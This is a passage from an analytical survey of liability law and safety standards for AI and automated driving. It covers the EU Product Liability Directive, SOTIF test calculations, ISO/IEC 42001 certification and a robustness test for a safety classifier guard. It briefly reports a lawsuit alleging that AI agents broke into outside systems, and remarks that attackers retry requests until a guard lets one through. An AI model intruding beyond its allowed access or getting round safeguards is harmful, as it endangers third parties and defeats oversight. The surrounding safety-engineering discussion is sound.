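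The EU has chosen liability without fault for defective products and is extending it to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts AI systems as products and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states must pass laws to implement it by December 9, and some will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

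Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or for property they use only for work. They must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective.

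If a claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, and that the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. The European Union gives the example of a product that cannot log information about its operation as the law requires.

The presumption is most useful where legal requirements are specific. A missing log is easy to prove, but it would be harder to show that a high-risk system lacked the "appropriate" level of accuracy the AI Act requires. The presumption also depends on requirements being in force, and the EU has postponed a core part of the AI Act. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so departing from one triggers the presumption only if the developer also failed to meet the legal requirement behind it.

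Other rules help claimants when the technology is hard to understand. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works.

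Compliance helps a manufacturer much less. The Directive contains no general defence for following the law or a standard. It does provide a defence if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect, for instance if the law mandated a design that turned out to be dangerous. A manufacturer that met a minimum but could lawfully have done more would not qualify.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A developer that followed a 2023 standard could not use this defence if later published research revealed the problem while the developer could still update the software. Member states can keep or introduce rules that remove the defence, within limits.

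Member states may not adopt rules that are stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except where it allows them to, and national law may not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A member state therefore could not give compliant AI developers a safe harbor from claims under the Directive. It has more freedom with claims based on fault, which remain largely a matter of national law.

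The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims about AI in 2022 but formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

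### Whether voluntary AI standards already define reasonable care

Kierans and colleagues think voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States, and give the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework as an example. They also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce a company's liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence.

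Because of this, a jury will probably hear about AI standards, but the standards won't necessarily define reasonable care. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models, and they thought it was unclear how courts would define the duty of care. An industry custom is also hard to identify when each developer writes a different framework. Many AI standards describe how to organise risk management without setting an acceptable level of risk, so a developer can follow one and still release a dangerous model. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry, where serious safety problems persisted before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance procedures.

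A voluntary standard probably hurts a developer that ignored it more than it protects one that followed it. A developer's own published policy can have the same effect. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had weakened its written rules on how ChatGPT should respond to talk of self-harm. American courts usually let juries consider a company's internal rules but do not treat them as the legal standard of care, partly because that would give companies a reason to write weaker ones.

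More lawsuits could test these arguments. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced against the company in the same week.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) concerns events closer to the severe risks that safety frameworks address. In November, this nonprofit and three others sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California, alleging that AI agents had broken into outside systems. They want a court order rather than damages, so a judge could tell the developers to change their practices without deciding whether any of them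 had been negligent.

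## Automotive SOTIF: from acceptable risk to a test target

ISO 21448, the voluntary standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives carmakers a method for turning a judgment about acceptable risk into a number of hours of test driving. The method is precise, but the manufacturer has to supply the most important number, the acceptable level of risk.

### Harm without a fault

Different standards cover different reasons why an automatic emergency braking system might fail to stop for a pedestrian. If a wire in the camera has broken, the problem falls under ISO 26262, an older series of standards on faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. If a hacker has disabled the camera, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that the function is safe as designed, and look for faults that would make the car depart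 from the design. ISO 21448 covers cases where the design or the equipment isn't good enough, such as when the software does not recognise a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, even though nothing has broken and nobody has interfered.

ISO defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that engineers forgot, or a limit on performance, such as a camera's range. A car can have an insufficiency for years before a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, makes the car behave dangerously. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes.

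The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising the system, or switching on a highway function in a city. It does not cover deliberate abuse. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gave the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

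### From specification to release

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process and applies part of it to emergency braking. Engineers specify the function and its design, then look for hazards. One hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it. Engineers can drop a hazard if people can generally control the situation or if nobody would be hurt. Neither is true here, so they have to write an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk.

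Next, they search for insufficiencies and for the conditions that would trigger them. An engineer might ask how the system would classify a radar return from a low metal bridge, or a camera image of a billboard with a car on it. If the risk looks too high, the team changes the function, perhaps by adding a sensor or limiting the speed at which it operates, and repeats the process with the new specification.

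Otherwise, the team plans its tests and sets validation targets, which specify how much testing, and with what results, would show that the car meets the acceptance criterion. After the tests, reviewers examine the results and the team argues that the function is safe enough to release. The manufacturer then has to monitor cars on the road, partly to check its estimate of the remaining risk.

### Known and unknown scenarios

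ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The examples below are hypothetical.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car ahead stops on a dry road, and the system brakes correctly | Area 2: engineers know that the radar can mistake a low metal bridge for an obstacle |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd mix of fog and roadworks that nobody has considered, but that the system would handle | Area 3: a mirrored truck door makes the system brake, and nobody has thought of it |

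The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough. If a test driver meets the mirrored truck, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Once the engineers fix the software, it moves to area 1.

Engineers can test area 2 one scenario at a time, in simulation or on a track, and can check the sensors and planning software separately before testing the whole car. They cannot test area 3 this way, because its scenarios are unknown. Instead, the manufacturer drives a long way in varied conditions and counts how often the car does something dangerous. If the route resembles the driving that customers will do, the count covers unknown scenarios as well as known ones.

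### Choosing the acceptable level

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This bases acceptability on society's judgment, but an engineer can't tell from it how much risk society accepts. The examples in the standard's definitions, one accident "per X km" and no hazardous behavior in a "Y hour endurance run", also leave the manufacturer to fill in X and Y.

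Most manufacturers start from human drivers. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), a technical paper from the engineering society SAE, describes current methods as relying heavily on databases of deaths and on studies of ordinary driving. For unnecessary braking, an annex to ISO 21448 compares the system with human rear-end collisions. If people drive M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

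B = M / A

Suppose drivers in one country cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. That is one collision every 2 million km, so the system may brake unnecessarily at most once in that distance. A manufacturer that wants a safety factor of two would allow it at most once every 4 million km. ISO suggests using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the limit stricter.

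Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a form of positive risk balance, the principle that a system should prevent more harm than it causes. The comparison is strict because many unnecessary stops would not lead to a collision, but it is also lenient because it treats the system as able to prevent every rear-end collision that human drivers cause, which no system can.

ISO lists other ways to justify a criterion. Under the French principle GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as a comparable one already in use. Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) compares the added risk of death with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. A manufacturer can also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that no further improvement is feasible at a reasonable cost.

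The choice of principle matters in a negligence case. A car that crashes half as often as a human driver has a positive risk balance, but a court that weighed costs against benefits could still find the manufacturer careless if a $20 sensor would have prevented the accident. ALARP is the closest of these principles to the legal test because it also takes into account the cost of the next precaution. But it is the hardest to turn into a fixed number, because the result changes whenever sensors get cheaper.

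A low average risk can also hide a danger to a small group. A braking system might prevent thousands of collisions between cars yet regularly fail to detect people in wheelchairs. ISO therefore requires both a low overall risk and no known scenario that puts specific road users at unreasonable risk.

Some criteria don't use accident statistics. For a lane-keeping system that steers when it shouldn't, ISO suggests comparing the push with a gust of side wind, which drivers already know how to correct. Criteria can also vary with the severity of harm. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a separate limit on the crash rate for each class of injury.

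Limits can also be specific to a scenario. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to an AI model that drives from camera images, and tests how much sensor noise it can tolerate. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was needlessly strict for four of them. Under the proposed rule, the model passes a scenario if the noise stays below that scenario's limit and the share of severe errors stays within a set budget, which somebody still has to choose.

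### From accepted harm to hours of driving

Serious injuries are so rare that a test fleet could drive for centuries without learning whether it meets the criterion. Another part of the annex gets around this by counting the dangerous behavior that comes before an injury, which is more common. It connects the two with a formula:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the rate of the hazardous behavior. P(E) is the probability that someone is exposed when the behavior occurs. P(C) is the probability that, once someone is exposed, nobody controls the situation. P(S) is the probability that the result is then severe enough to count as the harm.

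The following figures are illustrative. A manufacturer accepts one serious injury from unnecessary braking in 100 million hours of driving. When the car brakes unnecessarily, there is a 0.05 chance that another car is following too closely. If so, there is a 0.1 chance that its driver cannot avoid a collision, and a collision has a 0.2 chance of seriously injuring someone. Multiplied together, these make 0.001, so one unnecessary stop in a thousand causes a serious injury. The car may therefore brake unnecessarily at a rate of

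R = 0.00000001 / 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour

or once in 100,000 hours.

To turn this limit into a validation target, the annex assumes that unnecessary stops occur independently and at a constant average rate. The zero-failure calculation used earlier for stop drills then applies, with hours in place of drills. The probability of seeing no unnecessary stops in T hours is e^(−RT), and setting it to 5% gives

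T = −ln(0.05) / R = 2.996 / 0.00001, or about 300,000 hours

A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would finish the 300,000 hours of testing in 300 days. If the manufacturer counted serious injuries instead of unnecessary stops, it would need 300 million hours, which would take the same fleet more than 800 years.

If the car brakes unnecessarily even once during the test, it fails. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the team can't then extend the test, because extra chances make an unsafe system more likely to pass by luck.

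A car that brakes unnecessarily once in a million hours is ten times better than the limit, but it still has a 26% chance of failing the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, a car has to be about 58 times better than the limit. A manufacturer that aims only to just meet the limit will almost certainly fail its own test.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found several problems with the formula, including that it leaves out some of the conditions the probabilities depend on. For example, the chance of a severe injury depends on what the car did wrong as well as on whether anyone could control the situation.

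The formula also deals with one hazardous behavior at a time, although several may cause the same harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of a sheet of ice that falls off a truck and hits the car behind. The car may have been following too closely or may have swerved badly when the ice fell. If a car has four such behaviors and each occurs as often as its limit allows, the car will cause four times the accepted harm.

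The most serious problem is that the annex treats the three probabilities as known from data on ordinary driving. But an automated car affects its own exposure. A system that works only when following another vehicle, or that favors highway routes, will spend more time behind trucks. In the braking example, suppose the true chance of losing control is 0.3 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the car brakes harder than a person would. After 300,000 clean hours, the manufacturer has shown only that serious injuries happen fewer than three times in 100 million hours. It would need 900,000 clean hours to support its original claim. Because these three probabilities reduce the required testing by a factor of a thousand, an expert witness would probably examine them more closely than the test driving.

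Engineers have looked for further ways to shorten the test. Before a car brakes unnecessarily, its software has to predict a collision that isn't going to happen, and it may make many such predictions without braking. A team can count these false predictions and separately estimate how often one leads to braking. Another approach uses redundant sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But their errors may not be independent, because heavy snow may blind both sensors.

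Betschinske and colleagues examined ten such approaches and found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads, and there is no consensus on how much driving is enough. For cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, a draft of another ISO document suggested about as much test driving as for today's human-supervised systems. The usual calculation would require far more driving than anyone could carry out. The draft's amount therefore reflects what manufacturers can do, and a court shouldn't assume that it corresponds to a particular level of safety.

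### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure calculation to traffic deaths. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

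At the same speed, the 300,000 hours in the braking example come to only 7.5 million miles. The test is shorter because it counts unnecessary stops, and the manufacturer uses the three probabilities to estimate how often those stops cause serious injury. The manufacturer isn't accepting more risk. Its limit of one serious injury in 100 million hours is one in 2.5 billion miles, a rate about 27 times lower than the death rate on American roads.

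Companies with driverless cars on the road have since compared their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published a study in 2025 of 56.7 million miles driven without a human. Its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than its researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. The 56.7 million miles were about a fifth of RAND's 275 million, enough to compare injuries but not deaths alone.

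The study is better evidence than a calculation based on assumed probabilities, because it measures actual harm. But a manufacturer can't collect such evidence before its first release. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so the result applies to a series of versions rather than the one on the road today.

### What a manufacturer has to do to comply

ISO marks requirements with the word "shall". Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 uses it only in the statements of objectives at the start of each clause, and that these are quite abstract. A manufacturer doesn't have to quantify any risk, though most of the methods that ISO suggests for setting a criterion are quantitative. By comparison, under guidance for civil aircraft, a failure with catastrophic effects must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

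The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), explicitly allowed a manufacturer to claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the 2022 edition also requires the manufacturer to document the proof in specified records. ISO 21448 is thus mostly a management-based requirement. Two manufacturers could both comply even if one accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other.

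Even the central terms are unclear. Putze and colleagues could not find a definition of "hazardous behaviour" in either ISO 21448 or ISO 26262, although the definitions of hazard and triggering condition depend on it. They conclude that SOTIF itself is not clearly defined. Engineers on a project can agree on a meaning, but in court each side's expert could choose whichever reading helped their case.

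Compliance with ISO 21448 still shows that the manufacturer looked for dangers in a function that had no faults, chose a limit on risk and wrote down its reasons. A judge can compare that limit with accident statistics or a rival's limit, and can check whether the fleet drove the planned hours. If the manufacturer never chose a limit, or chose it after seeing the test results, that should count against it.

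Regulators have already given ISO 21448 legal weight. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without constant supervision, and it requires the people who audit these systems for approval to be competent in the standard. According to Putze and colleagues, German rules on autonomous vehicles require a safety assessment that matches the state of the art, and complying with ISO 21448 satisfies that requirement. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

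An authority can therefore check the manufacturer's choice of X before anyone buys the car, as with the heart catheter in *Riegel*. But approval doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer from a later lawsuit, because permission to sell a car and liability for its defects are separate legal questions.

### Machine learning and the safety case

ISO 21448 applies to cars that use machine learning but was not written mainly for it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. It also covers systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

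The main addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a set of activities for the data. In ordinary software, engineers write down what the program should do. A machine-learning system learns much of this from examples, so if the training pictures contain few people in wheelchairs, the effect is the same as a gap in the specification. Engineers therefore analyse the safety of a dataset, write requirements for it, check it against them and maintain it over time. The document also includes guidance on how to retrain, retest and reapprove a model after release.

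ISO does not specify how safe an AI component must be, so each project has to make its own argument that the risk is acceptably low. In its view, it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching that level because uses vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. ISO reached nearly the same conclusion as Anthropic did with its "strong argument", even though a car's perception system has a much narrower job than a general-purpose model.

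UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, starts from the safety case. An independent assessor checks the manufacturer's case against long lists of topics it must address. For some topics, the manufacturer may leave something out if it explains why. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal, after release, that one of its claims was false. If the case claims that the car notices nearly all cyclists, for instance, the manufacturer could track how often the car notices one late.

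UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate or minimum number of test miles. But Putze and colleagues note that it has many more "shall" statements than ISO 21448, which makes omissions easier to prove. An injured cyclist's lawyer can show that a section on cyclists is missing much more easily than that an argument in an existing section is weak.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

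In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

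The claims that reached the jury were about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, not about a broken part. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of harm. The 2019 version came out three months before the crash, and its example of foreseeable misuse was a driver who stops paying attention while using a system like Autopilot. A lawyer could use that passage to show that the industry knew about the danger. It would be weaker evidence that the car should have been designed differently, because Tesla had developed Autopilot years earlier.

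快科技 doesn't mention standards in its account of the verdict or the appeal, and juries don't explain their reasoning, so the case offers little guidance on how a court would treat a carmaker that had followed ISO 21448. It does confirm that a carmaker can be liable even when the driver was plainly careless. Meeting federal vehicle standards would not have exempted Tesla from liability.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

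The most useful step for AI developers is the one from rare harms to the more common events that lead to them. Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. The developer can estimate how often the user is about to take the medicine, how often no pharmacist or relative notices the mistake, and how often the wrong dose causes serious harm. If those probabilities were again 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the developer accepted one serious injury in 100 million conversations about medicines, the chatbot could give a wrong dose in one such conversation in 100,000. About 300,000 conversations without a wrong dose would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the chatbot stays within that limit.

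A developer could collect that many conversations much faster than a carmaker could drive 300,000 hours, but the failures are harder to recognise. A test driver notices when the car brakes for no reason, while each dose the chatbot gives has to be checked by someone with medical knowledge. If that person misses one in ten wrong answers, the chatbot will look safer than it is.

The example works because it concerns one task. ISO 21448 requires engineers to describe the conditions in which a car is designed to operate (its operational design domain), such as highways in dry weather below a certain speed. But people can ask a general-purpose model about almost anything and connect it to software that its developer has never seen. No sample of conversations represents all future uses, and area 3 has no clear boundary. A company that uses the model only to answer questions about train tickets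 could draw such a boundary, so this part of the method may suit deployers better than developers.

Human drivers also give carmakers a baseline. Police and insurers record crashes, and road agencies estimate how far people drive. Some AI tasks have a similar baseline, such as how often doctors prescribe the wrong dose. But nobody has statistics on how often human experts help amateurs make biological weapons, and even if they did, most people would not accept the human rate as a target.

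ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate use of a system to cause harm. These are a small part of the danger from cars, but they are much of what safety frameworks for general-purpose models are meant to address, including the would-be weapon-makers in Anthropic's policy. The statistics would not work for deliberate misuse anyway, because an attacker searches for a request that gets through and can then repeat or publish it, so a safeguard that had blocked every attack for 300,000 hours could fail thousands of times the next day.

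## ISO/IEC standards: what an AI management certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, can apply to general-purpose models and their misuse as readily as to a shop's chatbot. It sets requirements for how an organisation makes decisions about AI but leaves most of those decisions to the organisation. A certifier can confirm that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business all hold certificates.

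### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work. ISO's standards on quality and information security have the same structure, so a company that already follows one of them can add AI to its existing system.

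The company first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. Its top managers write an AI policy, and the company sets objectives, which have to be measurable "if practicable". It writes criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and assesses its risks against them. It then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and recording where training data came from. None is compulsory, but the company must compare its own choices with the list and write a document, called a statement of applicability, that justifies what it includes and leaves out.

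The company then audits itself at planned intervals, using auditors it considers impartial, and its top managers review the results. When it finds that it hasn't followed the standard or its own rules, it has to correct the problem, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives companies guidance on assessing risks, and ISO says any organisation can customise it. Because the standard sets no requirements, a company can't fail it.

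### One risk assessment, from clause to file

Suppose a company runs the medicines chatbot described earlier, which sometimes recommends a wrong dose. The table shows how the standard applies to that risk. The entries in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | Entry in the company's file |
|---|---|
| Criteria for acceptable risk (clause 6.1.1) | No more than 1 wrong dose in 100,000 conversations about medicines |
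| A method that gives consistent, valid and comparable results (6.1.2) | Pharmacists check 300,000 randomly chosen conversations |
| The consequences, realistic likelihood and level of the risk (6.1.2) | Possible serious injury; 12 wrong doses found, or 4 in 100,000; high |
| Comparison with the criteria, and a priority (6.1.2) | Four times the limit; fix first |
| A treatment plan and a statement of applicability (6.1.3) | The chatbot shows doses only from an approved database |
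| Proof that the treatment works (8.3) | No wrong doses in another 300,000 conversations |
| Management's acceptance of the residual risk (6.1.3) | Signed by the head of product |
| A new assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes (8.2) | Every six months, and whenever the company changes the underlying model |

An auditor can check that the company wrote its criteria, followed its method and obtained the signature. The word "valid" also gives the auditor some grounds to object, for instance if the people checking the doses had no medical training. But the standard sets no limit on wrong doses. A rival could accept 1 wrong dose in 100 conversations, have a pharmacist check 500 conversations, find 4 errors and sign off without changing anything. Both companies could receive a certificate, although the rival accepts a thousand times as many wrong doses.

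Many risks are harder to count than wrong doses. Schellman, a certification company, cites the example of StackAware, a firm whose assessment included political bias and copyright infringement among the wider implications of its use of AI. Political bias has no agreed unit, so a company would probably have to describe its limit for that risk in words.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess separately how an AI system could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The company must consider the results, but the standard does not specify how much harm is too much.

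The standard is also lenient about failed tests. If a system misses the company's own test criteria, the Bureau of Indian Standards text advises the company to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" of its intended use, its performance requirements and its handling of the effects on people. The company in the table could therefore have responded to the 12 wrong doses by raising its limit to 5 in 100,000. But it would have had to record the change, and a lawyer for an injured patient could use the date to show that the company raised the limit after the errors.

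### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced on January 13 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that checks certifiers, had accredited Schellman. Anthropic called the certification independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

The certificate is evidence that an outside certifier examined how Anthropic manages AI and found that it met ISO/IEC 42001. It does not show that any Claude model is safe, because the standard does not require the certifier to decide that. The announcement does not include test results for any Claude model or state how much risk Anthropic accepts.

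A certificate also outlasts many of the models a company offered when it was certified. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, certificates last three years, with annual audits. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trouble assessing in February 2026, came out more than a year after Anthropic announced its certification. A certified company should treat a major new model as a significant change and reassess its risks, but it uses its own method and criteria. An assessment that rests partly on subjective judgment, as Opus 4.6's did, can still meet ISO/IEC 42001 if the company followed its method and kept a record.

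A certificate also applies only to a stated scope. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later it passed its first annual audit with "no findings". This means the auditor found no fault with the management system, not that Transcribe makes no transcription errors.

Anthropic's announcement does not name any products, but Anthropic lists the certificate on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. If the formal scope covered only those products, the certificate would be little evidence of how Anthropic trains models or uses AI agents internally. Anyone who relied on the certificate in court would have to start with its scope statement.

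### Why the EU asked for a different standard

The European Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the quality management system in the AI Act. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and a company looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. The AI Act is a product safety law meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people a product affects.

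An employer whose hiring tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants might record lawsuits and bad publicity as risks to its objectives, and the money saved on recruitment as an opportunity. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody sues and the employer meets all its objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess consequences for individuals, including applicants, and a note in the standard allows it to define risk in terms of harm, as safety engineers do. But the company can consider the harm and still accept it, because the standard sets no minimum level of protection.

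The freedom to choose controls was another obstacle. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith writes that a standard written for the Act cannot leave such decisions to the provider, for example by letting it select from a list of controls. He reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office thought ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. In the draft European replacement, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), "quality" means meeting the legal requirements.

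ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, and the British standards body, BSI, sells it as BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026). The new name may cause confusion, because "EN" marks a European standard but does not bring the presumption of conformity, which depends on a citation in the EU's Official Journal.

### When AI may be part of a safety system

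Engineers who build safety systems need to know whether a particular use of AI is acceptable, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, partly answers that question. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close.

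The report gives an example classification that combines how engineers use the AI with how well they can verify it. It has six usage levels, illustrated here with hypothetical uses around a robot arm.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | Recognises a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Warns staff that the safety camera is dirty |
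| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Helps to write the software that stops the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Plans routes that bring the arm near people less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Counts finished parts on a separate computer |

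The ISO/IEC report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III than in Class I.

An engineer can use the level and the class together to work out what to do. A Class II network that stops the arm must meet a suitable set of extra requirements. For a Class III network at any level from A1 to C, the report offers no solution, so the engineer would have to redesign the system, perhaps by isolating the network (level D) and using a simple light sensor to stop the arm. AI that keeps learning during use is also possible only at level D.

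This classification is closer to a usable rule than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because it marks some designs as unsupported. But it is only an example in a technical report, which contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it in the usual sense. The report was also written with machinery and physical harm in mind. One could apply the levels loosely to AI agents. A model that monitors other models would be at A1 if it could halt a job itself, and perhaps at A2 if it only alerted a person. Deciding whether the monitor belonged in Class II or III would be harder, and experts would probably disagree.

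A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. BSI says existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt it. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for engineers to use alongside those standards. ISO still listed Part 1 as a committee draft in mid-2026. The comment period for a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on April 11, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

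### A robustness test with a pass mark

ISO and IEC circulated another draft for comment in December 2025. ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical tests of a neural network's robustness, its ability to keep performing well when conditions change.

One of its tests checks whether typing errors change a system's answers. A developer could apply it to a classifier guard, the kind of model that screens requests for dangerous content:

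1. Before testing, set a threshold and justify it. Here, typing errors may change the guard's decision on fewer than 2% of requests.
2. Collect requests that represent the intended use, say 2,000 of them, and record whether the guard allows or blocks each one.
3. In each request, swap a randomly chosen letter with its neighbour, and run the guard again.
4. Count the changed decisions. If there are 24, the failure rate is 24 / 2,000, or 1.2%.
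5. Compare this with the threshold. Because 1.2% is below 2%, the guard counts as robust to typing errors.

The draft's rule uses the measured failure rate, so the guard would also pass with 3 changes in only 250 requests, which is again 1.2%. The smaller test is much weaker evidence. With 24 changes in 2,000 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.7%. With 3 in 250, that upper bound rises to about 3.1%, well above the threshold. A careful engineer would apply the threshold to the upper bound.

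The test measures whether the guard's decisions stay the same, not whether they are right, so a guard that allowed every request would get a perfect score. The failure rate also combines harmless requests that the guard starts to block with dangerous ones that it starts to allow, although the second is far worse. Random typing errors also imitate an attack poorly, because an attacker can keep changing a request until something works. The draft covers deliberate attacks separately, by measuring how often a system makes mistakes when someone alters its inputs within a fixed limit.

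The draft advises developers to use two other methods only to compare networks, since the scores do not show whether a network is robust enough. Developers also have to test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as typing errors together with slang, and repeat tests during operation, more often where the risk is high.

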